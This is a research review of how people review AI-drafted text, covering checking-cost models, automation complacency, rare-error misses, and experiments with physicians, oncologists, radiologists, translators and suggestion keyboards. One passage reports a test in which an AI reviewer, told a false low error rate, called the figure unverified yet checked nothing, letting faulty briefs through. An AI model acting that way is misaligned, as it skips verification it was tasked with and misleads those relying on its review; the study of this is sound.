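Lijo compares this with an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave management consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI averaged 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those given GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting averaged 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. Over-trust and low stakes would each produce this pattern. Consultants who knew GPT-4 might be wrong could still have decided that avoiding a mistake in an experiment wasn't worth another ten minutes. The published results can't distinguish between these explanations.

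### What depends on the assumptions

In the model, a draft contains at most one error that matters, a repaired draft is sound, and the chance of finding an error follows the curve above. The reviewer wants to minimise the total time everyone spends, and she sets her checking time in advance instead of stopping at the first error she finds. She never "corrects" a sentence that was right.

Some results depend heavily on the detection curve. When Lijo tried curves on which errors become easier or harder to find as the search goes on, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithmic formula, and the rate of escaped errors changed with draft quality. If the reviewer stops at the first error, the rate rises slightly as drafts improve, from 0.60% when 30% of drafts are faulty to 0.84% when 2% are. Lijo proves that the result about over-trust holds for any curve. A reviewer who underestimates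 the error rate never checks for longer or lets fewer errors through than one who knows it.

Omissions are a more serious difficulty for the model, because rereading a draft doesn't reveal them. Suppose rereading can't reveal a fifth of all errors. With the other numbers unchanged, 2.85% of drafts would go out with an error when the error rate is 10%, and 1.25% when it is 2%. Better drafts would then improve safety, because they contain fewer of the errors that checking can't catch. The claim that they save time without improving safety holds only for errors that a reviewer could find by looking longer.

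Lijo tested parts of the model on a language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which reviewed short financial briefs containing nine figures. It could look up each figure in the companies' filings. Under its instructions, a lookup counted as 3 minutes and an escaped error as 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When told the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but it almost always looked up either everything or nothing. When Lijo planted an error in 30% of the briefs but told the reviewer that the rate was 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups than when it was told the true rate, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, compared with none. An instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer described the 3% figure as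 unverified and then checked nothing.

The test shows that one AI reviewer, given explicit prices, largely followed them, but it gives no direct evidence about people. It also doesn't show whether escaped errors stay level as drafts improve, because nine lookups were enough to find every planted error, so a reviewer that checked everything let none through.

### Who pays for the mistake

Someone other than the reviewer may spend most of the 600 minutes in Lijo's example. Suppose she spends only 60 of them, perhaps on apologies and paperwork. Her own threshold is then 5/50, or 10%. If 10% of drafts are faulty and she considers only her own time, she should sign them all unread. She already judges the drafts correctly, so telling her their true error rate won't change what she does.

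In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) build their model around this difference between what a worker wants and what her employer wants. The worker chooses whether to do a task herself or hand it to the AI, and how thoroughly to check the result. She weighs success and failure against her own effort, while the employer usually has more at stake in getting the task right.

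In this model, a better AI can make the work worse. Suppose a worker succeeds 75% of the time on her own and can't spot the AI's errors. On the scale that Huang and colleagues use for their diagrams, success instead of failure is worth 14 to her. Suppose also that avoiding the effort of doing the task is worth 1 to her. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, she would lose 1.4 through extra failures by handing over the task, so she does it herself. If the AI improves to 70%, she would lose only 0.7, so she hands it over. The success rate then drops from 75% to 70%, and the employer, for whom success is worth 26, is worse off.

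Behaviour in this model changes abruptly, because a worker does best by handing over either every task of a given kind or none. Two colleagues with nearly the same ability to check can therefore work in completely different ways. A worker who gets slightly better at checking can even produce worse output, if the improvement leads her to start using an AI whose errors she still mostly misses. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that grows with the amount of work handed over, the change becomes gradual, but the other effects remain.

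Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with a clinician reading chest x-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of 38 cases. The AI did so in 36.8%. With the AI's help, the clinician did so in 39.5% and took about a third less time than when working alone. If the clinician always started from the AI's answer, these figures imply that checking caught about 9% of the AI's errors. Huang and colleagues present this as an example of fitting the model to data, not as a test of the model, and results from one clinician would be limited evidence anyway.

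There is better evidence that people weigh the effort of checking against what is at stake. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In one, 114 people earned a bonus of one cent per correct answer on some mazes and 50 cents on others. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when the bonus was higher. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI's route was easier to check. In another experiment, participants gave up some of their pay for explanations that were easier to read.

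These results support the direction of the formula but not its exact shape. A maze is also easier to check than a medical note, because anyone who follows the route on the screen can see whether it crosses a wall, whereas a false sentence in a note has no such visible sign of error.

The effort of correcting errors seems to matter too. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI-generated suggestions. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. Lijo's formula gives a reason. For the reviewer who loses only 60 minutes of her own time to a missed error, raising the repair time from 10 to 40 minutes lifts the threshold from 10% to 25%, because she would spend most of the time saved on the repair. The same experiment found that people who were sceptical of AI caught errors more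 reliably than those who favoured automation, as the account of over-trust would predict. But these attitudes were not randomly assigned, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways.

### Complacency and rare errors

Psychologists were explaining why people miss machines' mistakes long before language models drafted text, and they usually call one cause complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes it as monitoring a system less often than some normative rate, which leads to failures. To apply that definition, we need to know how much monitoring is enough, and Lijo's formula gives an answer. By this standard, a reviewer who cuts her checking from twelve minutes to four when the error rate falls from 10% to 2% isn't complacent, but she would be if she stopped checking altogether.

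Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments and concluded that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, clinicians are least likely to catch a decision-support system's errors when the system has been generally reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift.

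The economic and psychological accounts overlap here. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that rarely fail tend to underestimate the possibility of an error. When the waiting room is full, checking also takes time from other patients, so a doctor might reasonably do less of it. The accounts differ over the remedy. Telling reviewers the true error rate should solve the problem if false beliefs are its only cause. But if the problem is attention, a doctor who knows the error rate and intends to check will still miss things while answering the phone. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which people caught more failures when a system was less reliable, as the economic account predicts, but still fewer than when they did the task manually. Monitoring a machine may be a poor way to notice its mistakes,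 however many it makes.

A related problem is that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, as *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, the participants missed 7% of targets that appeared in half the images but 30% of those that appeared in one image in a hundred. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports the same effect in radiologists. The researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, and the radiologists missed far more of them there than in a later session where half the cases were positive.

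Lijo's model also predicts that reviewers miss a larger share of rare errors, but the change it predicts is much bigger than the one Wolfe observed. People missed 3.5 targets per hundred of Wolfe's images when half the images contained one, and 0.3 when only 1% did. If missing 3.5 per hundred had been the best trade-off, searching for targets that appear in 1% of images would not have been worth the time, yet people found 70% of them. The comparison is rough, since glancing at an image takes far less effort than checking a report, but other work suggests the same. In *Do people choose an optimal response criterion in an inspection task?*, ten people inspected simulated computer chips under varying defect rates and payoffs. The best-fitting model was expected utility with an allowance for "sluggish beta", the tendency to adjust one's standards in the right direction but not far enough.

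People also seem to give rarity more weight than the formula does. In Lijo's model, an error half as common as another deserves the same checking time if catching it saves twice as much. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards helped people find rare targets, but frequency had a stronger effect than reward when the two conflicted. A reviewer who behaves this way will spend too little effort on rare errors that could do great harm, such as a tenfold overdose, and too much on common slips. A single average error rate can hide this problem. In a baggage-screening study summarised in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

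Lijo's model differs most from the psychological research in assuming that a reviewer who looks at an error recognises it, so she misses it only if she stops too soon. Psychologists say that people who rarely see a target also demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that rarity made people much less willing to report a target but did not reliably change how well they could tell targets from other things. This reluctance was greater when people learned after every image whether they had been right, presumably because they kept hearing that there had been nothing to find. Effects were larger in smaller studies, so the average effect is probably somewhat inflated.

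People miss many targets because they stop searching too soon. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* notes that people often fail to look at a rare target before deciding that it isn't there. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that misses fell readily when searchers could correct their answers, which suggests that some misses were only hasty responses. But making people slow down hasn't reliably reduced misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which forcing slower responses didn't help. The only method that worked in those experiments was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and people received feedback. For drafts, the equivalent would be an occasional batch with many planted errors. However, the bursts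 also made people report more targets that weren't there, so reviewers might start changing correct sentences.

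## Experiments in which people review drafts with errors

Biro and colleagues (2025) directly tested how doctors review drafted replies to patients, which experiments with mazes, microchips and mammograms can only suggest. Their paper, *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed and edited AI-generated replies to 18 invented patient messages before "sending" them. Four of the replies contained serious errors.

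### Four errors in eighteen replies

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft had a typo in the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can kill without prompt treatment.

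PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal* reports that, among 20 physicians reviewing AI-drafted replies to patients, the average physician missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. One physician corrected all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply that contained an error. According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with each error. Only five flagged the ketoacidosis reply.

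Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 physicians missed each error and no more than nine sent the draft unedited, so at least four must have edited each faulty draft without correcting the error. A hospital that checked only whether drafts were edited would have counted those replies as properly reviewed.

The errors differ in what a reader needs to catch them. The misspelt drug name is visible in the draft, but a doctor can spot outdated vaccination advice only by knowing the current advice, and a missed emergency only by thinking about the patient's message afresh. Yet physicians missed each of the four errors at nearly the same rate. The experiment had too few physicians to rank the errors by difficulty, because 13 misses out of 20 is compatible with a true miss rate from about 41% to 85%.

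Afterwards, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy, 80% that they reduced mental workload, and 70% that they were accurate. Three-quarters called them empathetic, and the same share called them safe to use. Fourteen of the 18 drafts had none of the four errors, so even a physician who had caught every mistake could have found the drafts helpful and mostly accurate. The safety rating is harder to defend, because 19 of the 20 physicians had just sent a patient something wrong, but those who hadn't noticed an error had no reason to mark the drafts down for it.

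The physicians may have been less careful than usual because no real patient was waiting for these replies, though they also knew that researchers would look at their edits. Errors appeared in 22% of the drafts, and both Lijo's model and the research on rare targets predict that people would miss a larger share of the same errors if fewer drafts contained one. A realistic rate depends on what counts as an error. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) describes an automated checker that found 1,025 errors in 1,570 drafts, which would suggest a rate well above 22% if each error counted as serious.

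Clinicians in a working inbox can also ignore a bad draft and start again. Medical Economics and PcMED Project both describe the physicians' task as reviewing and editing, and neither mentions an option like San Diego's "Start Blank Reply" button for discarding a draft. If physicians had no such option, the experiment left out a useful filter. In the portal data, the checker found 0.27 errors per draft that clinicians used and 0.69 per draft they discarded. The filter may not catch the most important errors, since failures to send a patient for urgent care were slightly more common in the drafts clinicians used. But clinicians used only 132 drafts, so this difference of about one percentage point could come from one or two messages.

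The most important omission is a comparison group. No participants answered the same messages without a draft or reviewed drafts written by a person. Some of the 15 physicians who missed the ketoacidosis might also have missed it with no draft, and others with a draft written by a nurse.

### How edited replies come to resemble the draft

In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six radiation oncologists replied to messages from simulated cancer patients. GPT-4 generated 100 scenarios with patient questions, and an oncologist edited them to make them realistic. The six doctors first answered the messages as they would in practice, then edited GPT-4's replies until they were clinically acceptable to send. Each handled 26 messages in both stages, which gave 156 assessments of the drafts. The doctors' replies were longer and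 more consistent when they had GPT-4's help.

The oncologists judged the draft acceptable to send unedited in 58.3% of assessments and safe in 82.1%, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that ran the experiment. In 11 assessments (7.1%) they thought the draft posed a risk of severe harm if sent unedited, and in one a risk of death. Most of the harmful drafts were wrong about how urgent the patient's situation was, as were Biro's blood-clot and ketoacidosis replies.

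These drafts contained no planted errors, so there was no list of known mistakes to compare with the oncologists' judgements. The 7.1% covers only risks they noticed. If they overlooked dangers as often as Biro's physicians did, the true figure would be considerably higher.

The oncologists' own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169, and the edited versions 160. Two physicians sorted the replies' content into ten categories, such as patient education or an instruction to come in. Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the mix of content between the edited replies and the drafts, but a clear difference between the edited replies and those the oncologists had written themselves. GPT-4's drafts contained more education, self-care advice and contingency plans than the oncologists' own replies. They less often included an instruction to come in for an examination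 or a statement of what the doctor would do next.

Ordinary editing could produce this result even if every doctor was careful. A doctor deletes what is wrong, so sound advice that she would never have written stays in the reply. She adds only what she notices is missing. If the draft doesn't tell the patient to come in on Monday, for example, she may not think to add it, even if she would have included it in her own reply. The oncologists' task encouraged this kind of editing, because they had to make the draft acceptable, which is easier than turning it into the reply they would have chosen.

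Chen and colleagues suspect that the oncologists adopted GPT-4's assessment of the patient as well as its phrasing, because physicians who answered the same message agreed more when they edited its drafts than when they wrote their own replies. On Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the clinical content of their own replies scored 0.10 and that of the edited replies 0.52. Hospitals might welcome more consistent advice, but the agreement doesn't show that the advice was accurate, since the physicians could all have left out the same warning.

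The edited replies always came second, so tiredness or practice may account for part of the change. Still, these doctors had already answered the messages once, so they had more opportunity to form their own view than a doctor who opens a message and finds a draft beside it.

### What people include without a draft

The most direct test of whether a draft makes people overlook something comes from audio description, the narration that tells blind viewers what is happening on a screen. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026), 30 people who had never written audio description received guidelines and two half-hour training videos, then described five short videos each. They wrote one description from scratch and edited AI drafts for the other four. Some drafts came from a bare instruction to describe the scene, and others came from a better system that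 used professional guidelines and the context of earlier scenes.

The drafts already contained mistakes, and the researchers added none. In an origami lesson, the better draft told viewers to turn the paper 45 degrees, while the video showed a turn of 90. One of 13 editors corrected it. In a neuroscience lesson, the draft described a circle around the centre of a neuron, but the presenter had drawn it around the centre of one section. Only two of 15 editors revised the sentence, though a professional describer who reviewed the draft spotted the mistake. The novices could notice some spatial errors, since participants corrected a description that had the origami paper folded diagonally instead of horizontally.

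Descriptions of a cooking video provide a comparison that Biro's experiment lacks, with people who wrote without a draft. The video displayed an instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder, which both kinds of draft left out. Of the 16 people who described the video from scratch, 14 included the baking powder, so most people evidently could see the instruction. Five of the eight who edited the better draft added it, but only one of the six who edited the poorer draft did. The groups are tiny, and the difference between writing from scratch and editing the better draft could easily be chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the larger difference between writing from scratch and editing the poorer draft.

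Do and colleagues suggest that the obvious faults in the poorer drafts used up the editors' effort rather than putting them on guard. People deleted an average of 11.3 passages per session from these drafts, mostly because the passages repeated one another, compared with 1.1 from the better drafts. This explanation fits the physicians who edited a faulty reply but left its error in.

Reviewers can also add errors, which Lijo's model assumes they never do. One draft described fritters with chilli sauce, a detail the AI system had taken from the text accompanying the video on YouTube. The editors couldn't see that text on their screen, and the video showed only a red sauce. One participant rewrote the sentence to say that the fritters could be served with ketchup. Another improved a description of the film *Tangled* by adding that a character was hiding behind a clothes hanger, but still called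 her "the woman", as the draft did, instead of Rapunzel.

These participants were students and other young adults with no experience of the work, and a trained describer would probably have caught more errors. But lack of training can't fully explain the missed errors, because all of Biro's participants were practising physicians.

### When the evidence is in front of the reviewer

A radiologist has to look at the scan whatever the draft says, which should make a false sentence easier to catch. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024), one qualified radiologist and two trainees reported on 20 chest scans. They started half of their reports from a simulated AI draft and the rest from the standard template. The researchers used GPT-4 to build the drafts from the original reports and to plant one to three errors in half of the drafts.

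An independent radiologist then checked the signed reports for clinically significant errors. The average was 0.27 per report with an AI draft and 0.38 with the template, or about eight errors in 30 reports compared with 11 in 29. That difference is too small to support a conclusion. The median time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with an AI draft.

About 15 of the 30 AI-assisted reports must have started with at least one planted error. If all 30 together ended with about eight serious errors, the readers removed many of the planted ones, unless most of those were trivial. Acosta and colleagues don't report how many remained. They compared the faulty drafts and the sound drafts separately with the template and found no significant differences, but with three readers they could have detected only a very large difference. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a company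 that makes AI for radiology, and one of the four had co-founded it.

The template used as the control is also a kind of draft. It describes every organ as normal until the reader changes it, so for a patient with fluid around the lungs, it starts with a false sentence written by a person. By that comparison, the AI drafts did no worse than the human text radiologists already correct every day. But radiologists know that the template is the same for every patient and expect to change it, whereas an AI draft is presented as a description of the particular scan they are reading.

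A larger experiment with mammograms is much less reassuring. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard reporting scale. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rate fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

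All of the readers had the image in front of them, so having the evidence is plainly not enough to catch a wrong suggestion. The drop is the difference between scores with right suggestions and scores with wrong ones, so it may overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. Right suggestions presumably helped some readers find answers they would have missed, and a group with no suggestions might have scored somewhere in between. Accepting or rejecting a single category is also simpler than editing a report, where a reader can keep nine sentences and change the tenth.

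Translators who correct machine translations (post-editing) have the original text beside the draft. In *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025), professional translators post-edited biomedical abstracts and social media posts that had been machine-translated from English into Italian or Dutch. The researchers planted 13 critical errors, for example by negating a statement, changing a number or corrupting an acronym. They report that most of these were correctly identified in all three versions of the experiment that highlighted suspect words. This result does not show how many errors translators found without highlights.

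Mistakes can remain in a translation even when the reviewer has the original on the screen. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) compares how translators and language-technology specialists corrected the output of several translation systems. The translators tended to produce poorer final texts when the machine drafts were poorer. The specialists did about as well with the weakest system's output as with the others, and their final texts scored higher on average. The drafts contained no planted errors, so the scores can't show which mistakes the translators missed and which they saw but considered too minor to fix.

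### AI text or any text

People overlook errors in human writing too. It is harder to establish whether they overlook more when a machine wrote the text and, if so, whether the cause is how the text reads or what they believe about its source.

The number of corrections people make to AI and human drafts doesn't show whether they catch errors equally well in both. In *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models in radiology* (2023), experts corrected chest x-ray reports, some written by an AI system and some by other experts. For abnormal scans in one collection, they found 0.12 errors per AI report and 0.15 per human report. In another collection, they found 0.41 per AI report and 0.13 per human report. A low count could mean that a report had few errors or that its errors were hard to see. Only planting the same error in both kinds of report would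 distinguish between these explanations.

The best comparison of how people edit human and AI text is *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 45 computer-science papers from 2024 and had GPT-4o write a new abstract for each. Nearly 300 people with a background in the subject each edited three abstracts, with extracts from the paper alongside. Some received the published abstract and others the AI version, with or without being told which it was. To encourage careful editing, the researchers picked one of each person's three edited abstracts at random and paid a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted it.

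When the abstracts had no label, the editors changed an average of 310 characters in the human ones and 245 in the AI ones, with 225 abstracts in each group. They also rated the AI text as more readable, and people who found an abstract more readable edited it less. People with doctorates, however, made more changes to the AI abstracts. Hazra and colleagues think that experience of academic writing may help people recognise the typical features of AI prose, while less experienced writers mistake its fluency for quality. The researchers couldn't assign doctorates at random, so some other difference between the groups could be responsible.

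Fewer edits don't necessarily mean less careful checking. Nobody had planted errors, and the human abstracts had already passed peer review at leading conferences, so most of the changes were presumably matters of style. Reviewers accepted the edited versions at similar rates, 73% for the human abstracts and 71% for the AI ones, so the lighter editing didn't detectably hurt the AI abstracts' chances of acceptance. It might have done harm if the smoother text had contained a false result, but this experiment didn't test that.

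The labels are more informative about automation bias, because they changed what people believed without changing the text. If people deferred to machines, telling them that a machine had written an abstract should have reduced their edits. The average fell from 245 characters to 211, but that difference could well be chance. Telling people that a human had written the abstract reduced their edits more, from 310 characters to 248. This looks more like a general reluctance to rewrite someone else's work when its author is known than like trust in machines.

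Even reviewers in the unlabelled groups may have suspected that AI wrote their drafts. The people who edited 198 of the 225 unlabelled AI abstracts said they could often tell AI writing from human writing. They may have overestimated their ability, but people can do this to some extent. Hu and colleagues summarise a study by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 healthcare professionals judged replies to patients, half written by GPT-3.5 and half by doctors. They correctly identified the AI replies 73% of the time, but the doctors' replies only half the time. Chen's oncologists, who weren't told where the AI drafts came from, thought 31% of them were written by humans.

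*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI tools as reviewers of ten psychology papers written by people and containing a total of 100 planted errors. The best tool caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the tools caught 93, and the seven they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. So the difficulty of catching omissions doesn't depend on human inattention or on trust in a machine author.

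The baking-powder result is the best reason to think that drafts do harm beyond the ordinary difficulty of proofreading. But it compares a draft with no draft, and a careless human assistant's draft might have had the same effect. To find out, researchers could give one group of physicians the ketoacidosis reply and tell them that a nurse had drafted it, give a second group the same reply and tell them that an AI had, and have a third group answer the child's case without a draft. If the first two groups missed the emergency equally often and the third usually caught it, the cause would be starting from a draft, whoever wrote it. If physicians caught it in the nurse's draft but not in the AI's, the cause would be their trust in the AI. If all three groups missed it about as often, the 15 physicians who sent Biro's reply would probably have missed the emergency without a draft too.

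## How the design of the screen changes what is accepted

The hospitals in San Diego and Groningen gave their clinicians different reply screens. The designer of such a screen decides what the reviewer sees first and how much work it takes to accept, change or ignore the AI's text. Many experiments on these design choices use phone keyboards and email, where people accept a few words at a time. Others, including two from 2026, test screens where people approve or reject longer pieces of AI output.

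### From prediction to keypress

Suggestion interfaces differ in what triggers a suggestion. The editor in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) offers one only when the writer presses a button. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), an experiment with Indian and American writers, the software requested a suggestion from OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever the writer stopped typing for a tenth of a second. The model took about another half second to respond.

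The model predicts which words are likely to come next, given the text so far and any instructions. In the experiment with Indian and American writers, the instructions included the essay topic and a limit of ten words. If the screen has room for several suggestions, the software ranks the candidates and keeps the top few. It usually ranks them by probability, so a likely phrase comes first whether or not it is true.

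Google's Smart Reply brought one-tap replies to email. In *Smart Reply* (2016), Kannan, Kurach and colleagues reported that it assisted with 10% of mobile replies in Google's Inbox by Gmail app. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) describes how the system chose its suggestions. One model estimated whether an email would probably get a short answer. If not, the app offered nothing. Otherwise, a second model scored possible replies and picked about 100. A final step removed near-duplicates and cut the list to about three, including a "no" if the other two meant "yes", or vice versa.

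A phone keyboard shows its suggestions in a row above the keys, and a desktop editor often shows one in grey after the cursor. The writer taps a suggestion or presses Tab to insert it. In the *Who Owns the Text?* editor, Tab inserts the suggestion only up to the next punctuation mark, so the writer accepts a long sentence in pieces.

Rejecting a suggestion usually takes no action, because the writer just keeps typing. The writers who had GPT-4o's help saw 12,015 suggestions and accepted 1,476 (12.3%). They pressed the Escape key to dismiss only 0.6% of the rest. More than two-thirds of the rejected suggestions disappeared within half a second, probably before the writer had considered them. The low acceptance rate therefore doesn't show that people were choosy. Even at that rate, suggestions supplied an average of 53% of the characters in the Indian writers' essays and 42% in the Americans'.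 The software made about 46 suggestions per essay, and accepting five or six was enough to fill about half of a short essay.

### Words, sentences and paragraphs

The number of suggested words a writer sees at once affects how many she accepts, even if the suggestions are the same. In *On Suggesting Phrases vs. Predicting Words for Mobile Text Composition* (Arnold, Gajos and Kalai, 2016), 20 students wrote restaurant reviews on a touchscreen keyboard that offered three possible next words. For half of the reviews, the keyboard also previewed the five words that would follow each option. Tapping the same button repeatedly inserted the same phrase with or without the preview, so only the display differed.

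With the preview, 45% of the words in the reviews came from suggestions, compared with 28% without it. Students also seem to have accepted whole phrases at a time. Nearly a quarter of their successive taps on suggestions came less than 0.3 seconds apart with the preview, compared with 0.3% without it. That is too fast to reconsider each word.

Arnold and colleagues left out 19 of the 80 reviews because suggestions had supplied more than 95% of the text. This is reasonable in a study of how people write, but it removed the reviews most similar to sign-off on a machine's draft. The keyboard also used a simple model built from Yelp reviews, and people would probably accept a current model's phrases more often.

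Dhillon, Molaei and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration*, compared GPT-3 suggestions for the next sentence with suggestions for the next paragraph. They recruited 131 people through an American university's health system and watched over Zoom as each wrote three short argumentative essays, one alone, one with sentence suggestions and one with paragraph suggestions. On a seven-point scale, raters scored the essays written with sentence suggestions 0.29 points lower than those written alone, and the essays written with paragraph suggestions 0.18 points higher.

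Dhillon and colleagues think that sentence suggestions interrupted people, who had to keep switching between their own thoughts and the model's text. Paragraphs gave them a larger structure to adapt. Paragraph suggestions may also have raised the scores simply because GPT-3 wrote more of the essay. The raters judged whether an essay answered the question, how concise it was and how well argued it was, so a well-argued essay with a false statistic could have scored highly.

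People made roughly 2,400 edits when they wrote alone, about 334 fewer with sentence suggestions and about 795 fewer with paragraph suggestions. These figures count every addition, deletion and change, so much of the drop may come from typing less. It doesn't show that people corrected the model's paragraphs less carefully than its sentences.

The amount of text suggested at once also affects what kind of work the person does. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) summarises an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which people who received suggestions for whole emails became editors and finished faster. People who received one sentence at a time felt more in control and wrote more original content. A hospital that offers its doctors whole replies therefore makes them reviewers, with the problems that Biro's experiment found in reviewing.

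### One option or several

A longer list of suggestions takes more time to read but gives the writer a better chance of finding a phrase that fits. Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) measured both effects in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input*. In their study, 156 people each wrote four short work emails, with zero, one, three or six suggestions shown at a time. The suggestions were up to four words long and came from GPT-2, an early language model that the researchers had trained further on office email.

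| Suggestions shown at once | Share of lists from which people accepted and kept one | Share of accepted suggestions they then changed | Average time per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 196 seconds |
| One | 10% | 26% | 188 seconds |
| Three | 15% | 20% | 209 seconds |
| Six | 19% | 18% | 247 seconds |

When people were shown more suggestions, they accepted suggestions more often and changed them less. Only the list of six clearly slowed them down, and the other differences in time could be chance. Most people (62%) thought three suggestions was the right number. The typical rating was "too few" for one suggestion and "too many" for six.

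The fall in later changes is a problem for anyone who measures review by edit distance. A reviewer who has read six phrases and picked the best has exercised more judgement than one who accepted the only phrase offered, but she is likely to make fewer edits afterwards.

People also chose suggestions near the top of the list more often. With six on screen, they selected 5.8% of those in first place and 1.6% of those in last. People may have read from the top and stopped early, but the first suggestion was probably also the best fit and the easiest to accept, because the software listed the most probable phrase first and let people accept it with a single press of Tab. Listing the suggestions in random order would separate the effect of position from that of fit.

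Non-native speakers of English accepted suggestions more often than native speakers, and a longer list of suggestions increased their acceptance more. The list may give them wording they couldn't easily have produced, while it mostly saves native speakers some typing.

### Why suggested text becomes more alike

Predictive text offers the most likely words, so people who accept them should write more predictably. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, tested this with 109 people, who each wrote captions for 12 photographs on their own touchscreen devices. The keyboard always showed three suggested words, never showed any, or showed them only when the model's confidence was fairly high.

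The researchers called a word predictable if it would have been among the three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter. They could also apply this test to captions typed without suggestions, which made the three sets comparable. Captions written with suggestions contained an average of 5.6 unpredictable words, compared with 6.7 in those written without them. They were also slightly shorter, at 13.9 words instead of 14.6.

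Arnold and colleagues suggest that the keyboard sometimes led people to skip a word. For example, someone describing a player "on a green tennis court" is about to type "green" when the keyboard offers "tennis", so she taps it and leaves out the colour. The finished caption contains nothing false, and a reader can't tell that the colour is missing. Of the captions people wrote without suggestions, 69% contained at least one place where a suggestion could have caused a skip like this. The researchers thought of this explanation after seeing the data, and it needs its own test. If it is right, even a one-word suggestion can cause the kind of omission that Do's editors left in their drafts.

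The model had no access to the photographs, so it suggested words that are common in captions generally. Only the writer knew what each picture showed.

Showing suggestions only when the model was confident halved their expected frequency. People used fewer predictable words than with the keyboard that always made suggestions, but their captions still contained about 0.9 fewer unpredictable words than captions typed without suggestions. A confidence threshold removes the model's poorer guesses but keeps the ones people are most inclined to accept.

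The suggestions reduced typing errors. Of the 124 captions with a typo, 73 came from the keyboard without suggestions, although people used it for only a third of all captions. The experimental keyboard had no autocorrect, so the benefit on an ordinary phone is probably smaller.

In Buschek's experiment, people writing a birthday email used four-word phrases containing "lovely" 14 times as often without suggestions as with them. With suggestions, phrases from "hope you are doing well" became 4 to 12 times as common. Emails confirming an interview were just as polite with suggestions, but references to the conversation the two people had just had, such as "we just spoke on", were 10 to 12 times as common without suggestions.

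### Slanted suggestions

Typical wording is more typical of some groups than others. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing* concludes that suggestions pushed people's writing towards Western styles. The researchers recruited 60 people who had lived only in India and 58 who had lived only in the United States, and gave about half of them suggestions from GPT-4o. Everyone wrote about a favourite food, a public figure and a holiday or festival, and wrote an email asking for leave. GPT-4o's most frequent suggestions included pizza and sushi for the food topic and Christmas for the holiday topic.

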